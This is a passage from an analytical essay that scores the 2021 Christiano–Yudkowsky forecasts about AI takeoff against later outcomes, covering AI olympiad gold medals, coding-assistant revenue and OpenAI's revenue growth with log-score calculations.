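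| Olympiad | Problem 6 | Problem his rule selects | Solved by an AI under the terms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Combinatorics | 6 | No |
| 2023 | Geometry | 3 | No |
| 2024 | Algebra, with combinatorics as problem 3 | 3 | No |
| 2025 | Combinatorics | 6 | No |

The rule mattered in 2024, when DeepMind's systems solved problem 6, a question about functions that only five contestants solved, but failed on problem 3. If Christiano had named problem 6 every year, his forecast would have survived only because of the time limit. He had written the exception because he thought machines would find many algebra problems easier than unusual combinatorics problems. That turned out to be a good guess, since DeepMind's two failures in 2024 were both in combinatorics, as was the one problem that neither company's system solved in 2025.

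Christiano's log score for his forecast on the hardest problem is log₂(0.96), or −0.06, close to the maximum of zero. The score does not put him ahead of Yudkowsky, who gave no probability for that problem even though Christiano invited him to.

The commenters had also disagreed about this forecast. One thought that solving the hardest problem was more likely than winning gold, since the rule might select a problem with a short mechanical proof. He gave the example of a 2005 problem that a standard algebraic method could settle in one line. Another commenter, a former olympiad silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought that gold was much easier. He said that an AI with special methods for geometry and equations might have scored 35 points in 2015 without coming close to solving the final problem, which was in combinatorics. In 2025, two AI systems scored exactly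 35 and missed the final combinatorics problem, though their methods were far more general than those he had in mind.

Christiano made another forecast in the 2021 thread that has had less attention and is closer to the dispute about takeoff. If an AI did win gold, he gave only about a 20% chance that it would solve all six problems. He thought Yudkowsky might expect AI to jump right past the human level, or at least give it 50%. Neither winner solved all six. If 50% really was Yudkowsky's view, Christiano would gain

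log₂(0.80 / 0.50) ≈ 0.68 bits

which is two thirds of what he lost on the gold medal. Yudkowsky never confirmed the number, so this can't go on anyone's record. It does show how much the final tally depends on which questions the two men happened to finish negotiating.

### Why a gold medal says little about takeoff

In his 2022 post, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change takes the odds of a hard takeoff from 3 to 7 up to even, a factor of about 2.3, or 1.2 bits, which is a substantial update from one mathematics contest. His reason was that a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit AI progress more than slow, smooth scaling does.

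He added that the change would be smaller if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. I also think the way it happened weakens his reason for changing his mind. A silver medal came between the theorem prover of early 2022 and the gold medals, and it was public a year before the golds. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Wei's summary of the progress, which is measured by how long top human solvers need per problem: about 0.1 minutes for an early test of school arithmetic, 1 minute for the next test, 10 minutes for an American qualifying contest, and 100 minutes for the olympiad. The tests look much more like a series of intermediate steps than a single unexplained leap, although OpenAI chose them afterwards, so they don't show a trend that anyone had predicted.

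Christiano also described the bet's limits. He called it a brute test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had essentially no trend line to extrapolate, so a wrong forecast could not discredit extrapolation. He had already admitted in the 2021 thread that nobody can extend a trend that far from so early a point. Companies had also invested little in theorem proving, and his claim that progress is continuous applies to crowded fields with heavy investment. Finally, theorem proving had little economic importance, so the result is weak evidence about how much companies will invest in important kinds of AI before takeoff.

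He published these caveats in the same post as his forecast, more than three years before the contest that settled the bet, so they are less suspect than if he had first raised them after losing. They would also have limited what he could claim if he had won.

Part of the problem is that the two men bet on a date. Christiano said in 2021 that an olympiad gold could come well before AI had a massive economic effect, and that he would be surprised only if it came within three years. If his view of takeoff allows gold in 2028, gold in 2025 shows that progress was faster than he expected, but not that it was less continuous. Yudkowsky's view doesn't require gold by any date either. He gave it a higher probability mainly because he thought the field's future was hard to predict.

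In his 2025 statement, Christiano gave a different explanation for his low number. He thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating the difficulty of a task in his own area, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the topic on which he most disagreed with Christiano. A forecast challenged because it seems the most wrong is probably worse than the forecaster's others, so losing on it is weaker evidence about the others than losing on a randomly chosen topic would be. Christiano also said that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, so he did not attribute the whole error to his own psychology.

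He was wrong about the method too. His main worry had been that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold in a lucky year with a low threshold. Instead, a general language model won by writing ordinary proofs, and Wei emphasised that OpenAI had not used a narrow method designed for the olympiad. This may be more interesting for the question of takeoff than the medal itself, because the same kind of system that writes code and answers questions also reached this level in mathematics. Neither man had given a probability for a general language model winning this way.

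### What Codex would earn

Their other near-term disagreement was about Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on computer code and released in August 2021. Yudkowsky said it had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level, given that earlier coding assistants were not useful. Christiano answered that Codex wasn't useful yet either, but that it was a radically better demonstration and would become useful gradually as people improved it.

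He therefore expected its value to be modest compared with the cost of research. He thought it might quickly reach something below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he shouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it improved dramatically within two and programmers adopted it everywhere.

Taking the top of Christiano's range as the figure for 2021, his curve is

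revenue = $10 million × 2^(years since 2021)

which gives $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. OpenAI retired the original Codex in 2023 and later reused the name for another product, so the sensible comparison is with coding assistants in general. Anthropic said that its assistant, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in November 2025, six months after its general release. Anysphere, which makes the code editor Cursor, said that month that it had also passed $1 billion. These are the companies' own figures, and annualised revenue is a recent month multiplied by twelve, so it runs ahead of what a fast-growing company actually earns in the year.

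Even so, two products alone were bringing in about $2 billion a year, 12.5 times the amount on Christiano's curve, which would not have reached that level until 2029. Revenue had grown by an average factor of at least 3.8 a year from his starting point, compared with the 2 he had suggested. He was right that coding assistants would earn little at first and then a great deal more, but he badly underestimated how fast their revenue would grow.

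Whether Yudkowsky gets any credit for this depends on how confident Christiano was. Christiano's curve implied four doublings by 2025, and there were at least 7.6. Yudkowsky was open to both stagnation and a leap, so suppose his forecast was a bell curve centred on the same four doublings with a standard deviation of five, which allows for almost any result. If Christiano's standard deviation was 1.5 doublings, the outcome favours Yudkowsky by about 2.1 bits. If it was 3, their scores are almost equal. Had revenue followed the curve, a standard deviation of 1.5 would have put Christiano ahead by 1.7 bits. He introduced his figures with "maybe something like", which suggests a wide spread, so I would count this as a miss for Christiano but not much of a win for Yudkowsky.

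Christiano and Yudkowsky had considered betting on whether income would follow a smooth exponential or something "jumpier", but each saw a way the test could be unfair. Christiano pointed out that programmers would take time to adopt a new tool, which could hide a jump in ability. Yudkowsky replied that competition might keep earnings far below the value of the product. They never settled on a measure of jumpiness, and without one the later figures support either description. Claude Code went from nothing to $1 billion in half a year, which looks like a jump. But other companies had already been selling similar tools for years, as Christiano expects to happen before any product in a field becomes a very big deal.

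Yudkowsky made one remark that looks good now. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a relatively unregulated product such as Codex or AI companions. But he immediately added that he was reluctant to bet on the future at all, and he gave no probability.

### Revenue from the GPT models

Barnett made a less precise forecast in the same debate, that revenue from GPT-3 would look continuous once it rose above zero. OpenAI doesn't publish separate revenue for GPT-3, so the only available test is the company's total revenue, which mostly comes from later models.

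| Date | OpenAI's revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About $28 million for the year | The Information, from unnamed sources |
| August 2023 | Annualised revenue above $1 billion | A press headline |
| 2025 | $13.1 billion for the year | CNBC |
| End of 2025 | Annualised revenue of $20 billion | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | Annualised revenue of $25 billion | The Information |

A comment on Manifold's *Will OpenAI have $1 billion in revenue in 2025?* quotes the August 2023 headline, and a commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* collected the last three figures. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew twentyfold in the 28 months from August 2023 to the end of 2025, doubling about every 6.5 months. It grew by another quarter in the roughly two months to February, which is almost the same rate. Barnett's description fits this period closely.

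It fits the preceding year less well. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and its revenue went from $28 million in 2022 to an annualised pace of more than $1 billion in August 2023. Comparing a year's revenue with an annualised figure exaggerates the increase, but the roughly 36-fold rise is still far steeper than anything that followed. Vaniver had agreed with Barnett only until another major change came along, and ChatGPT was such a change. Barnett had not said how steep a curve could be and still count as continuous, so a gradualist can call the rise a steep section of a continuous curve, while a critic can call it the moment when a product crossed an unknown threshold of usefulness.

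Three months after GPT-3 appeared, Hanson took a more definite position on this revenue by betting that the GPT line of language models would generate less than $1 billion from customers before 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will Robin Hanson win a bet* (2020). The question resolved against him. At the pace OpenAI had reached in August 2023, the sixteen months left before 2025 would alone have brought in about $1.3 billion. The question doesn't include the odds, so a log score can't be calculated for his bet.

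Hanson lost because he underestimated how much people would soon pay for language models. His loss does not favour Yudkowsky over Christiano, who had predicted rapidly rising investment in AI and growing value across many industries. Yudkowsky had told Christiano that he would be only mildly surprised if, in ten years, AI was a pretty big deal but there was still no "crazy AGI" (artificial general intelligence). He imagined a much better Codex by then, and AI companions as a hundred-billion-dollar industry.
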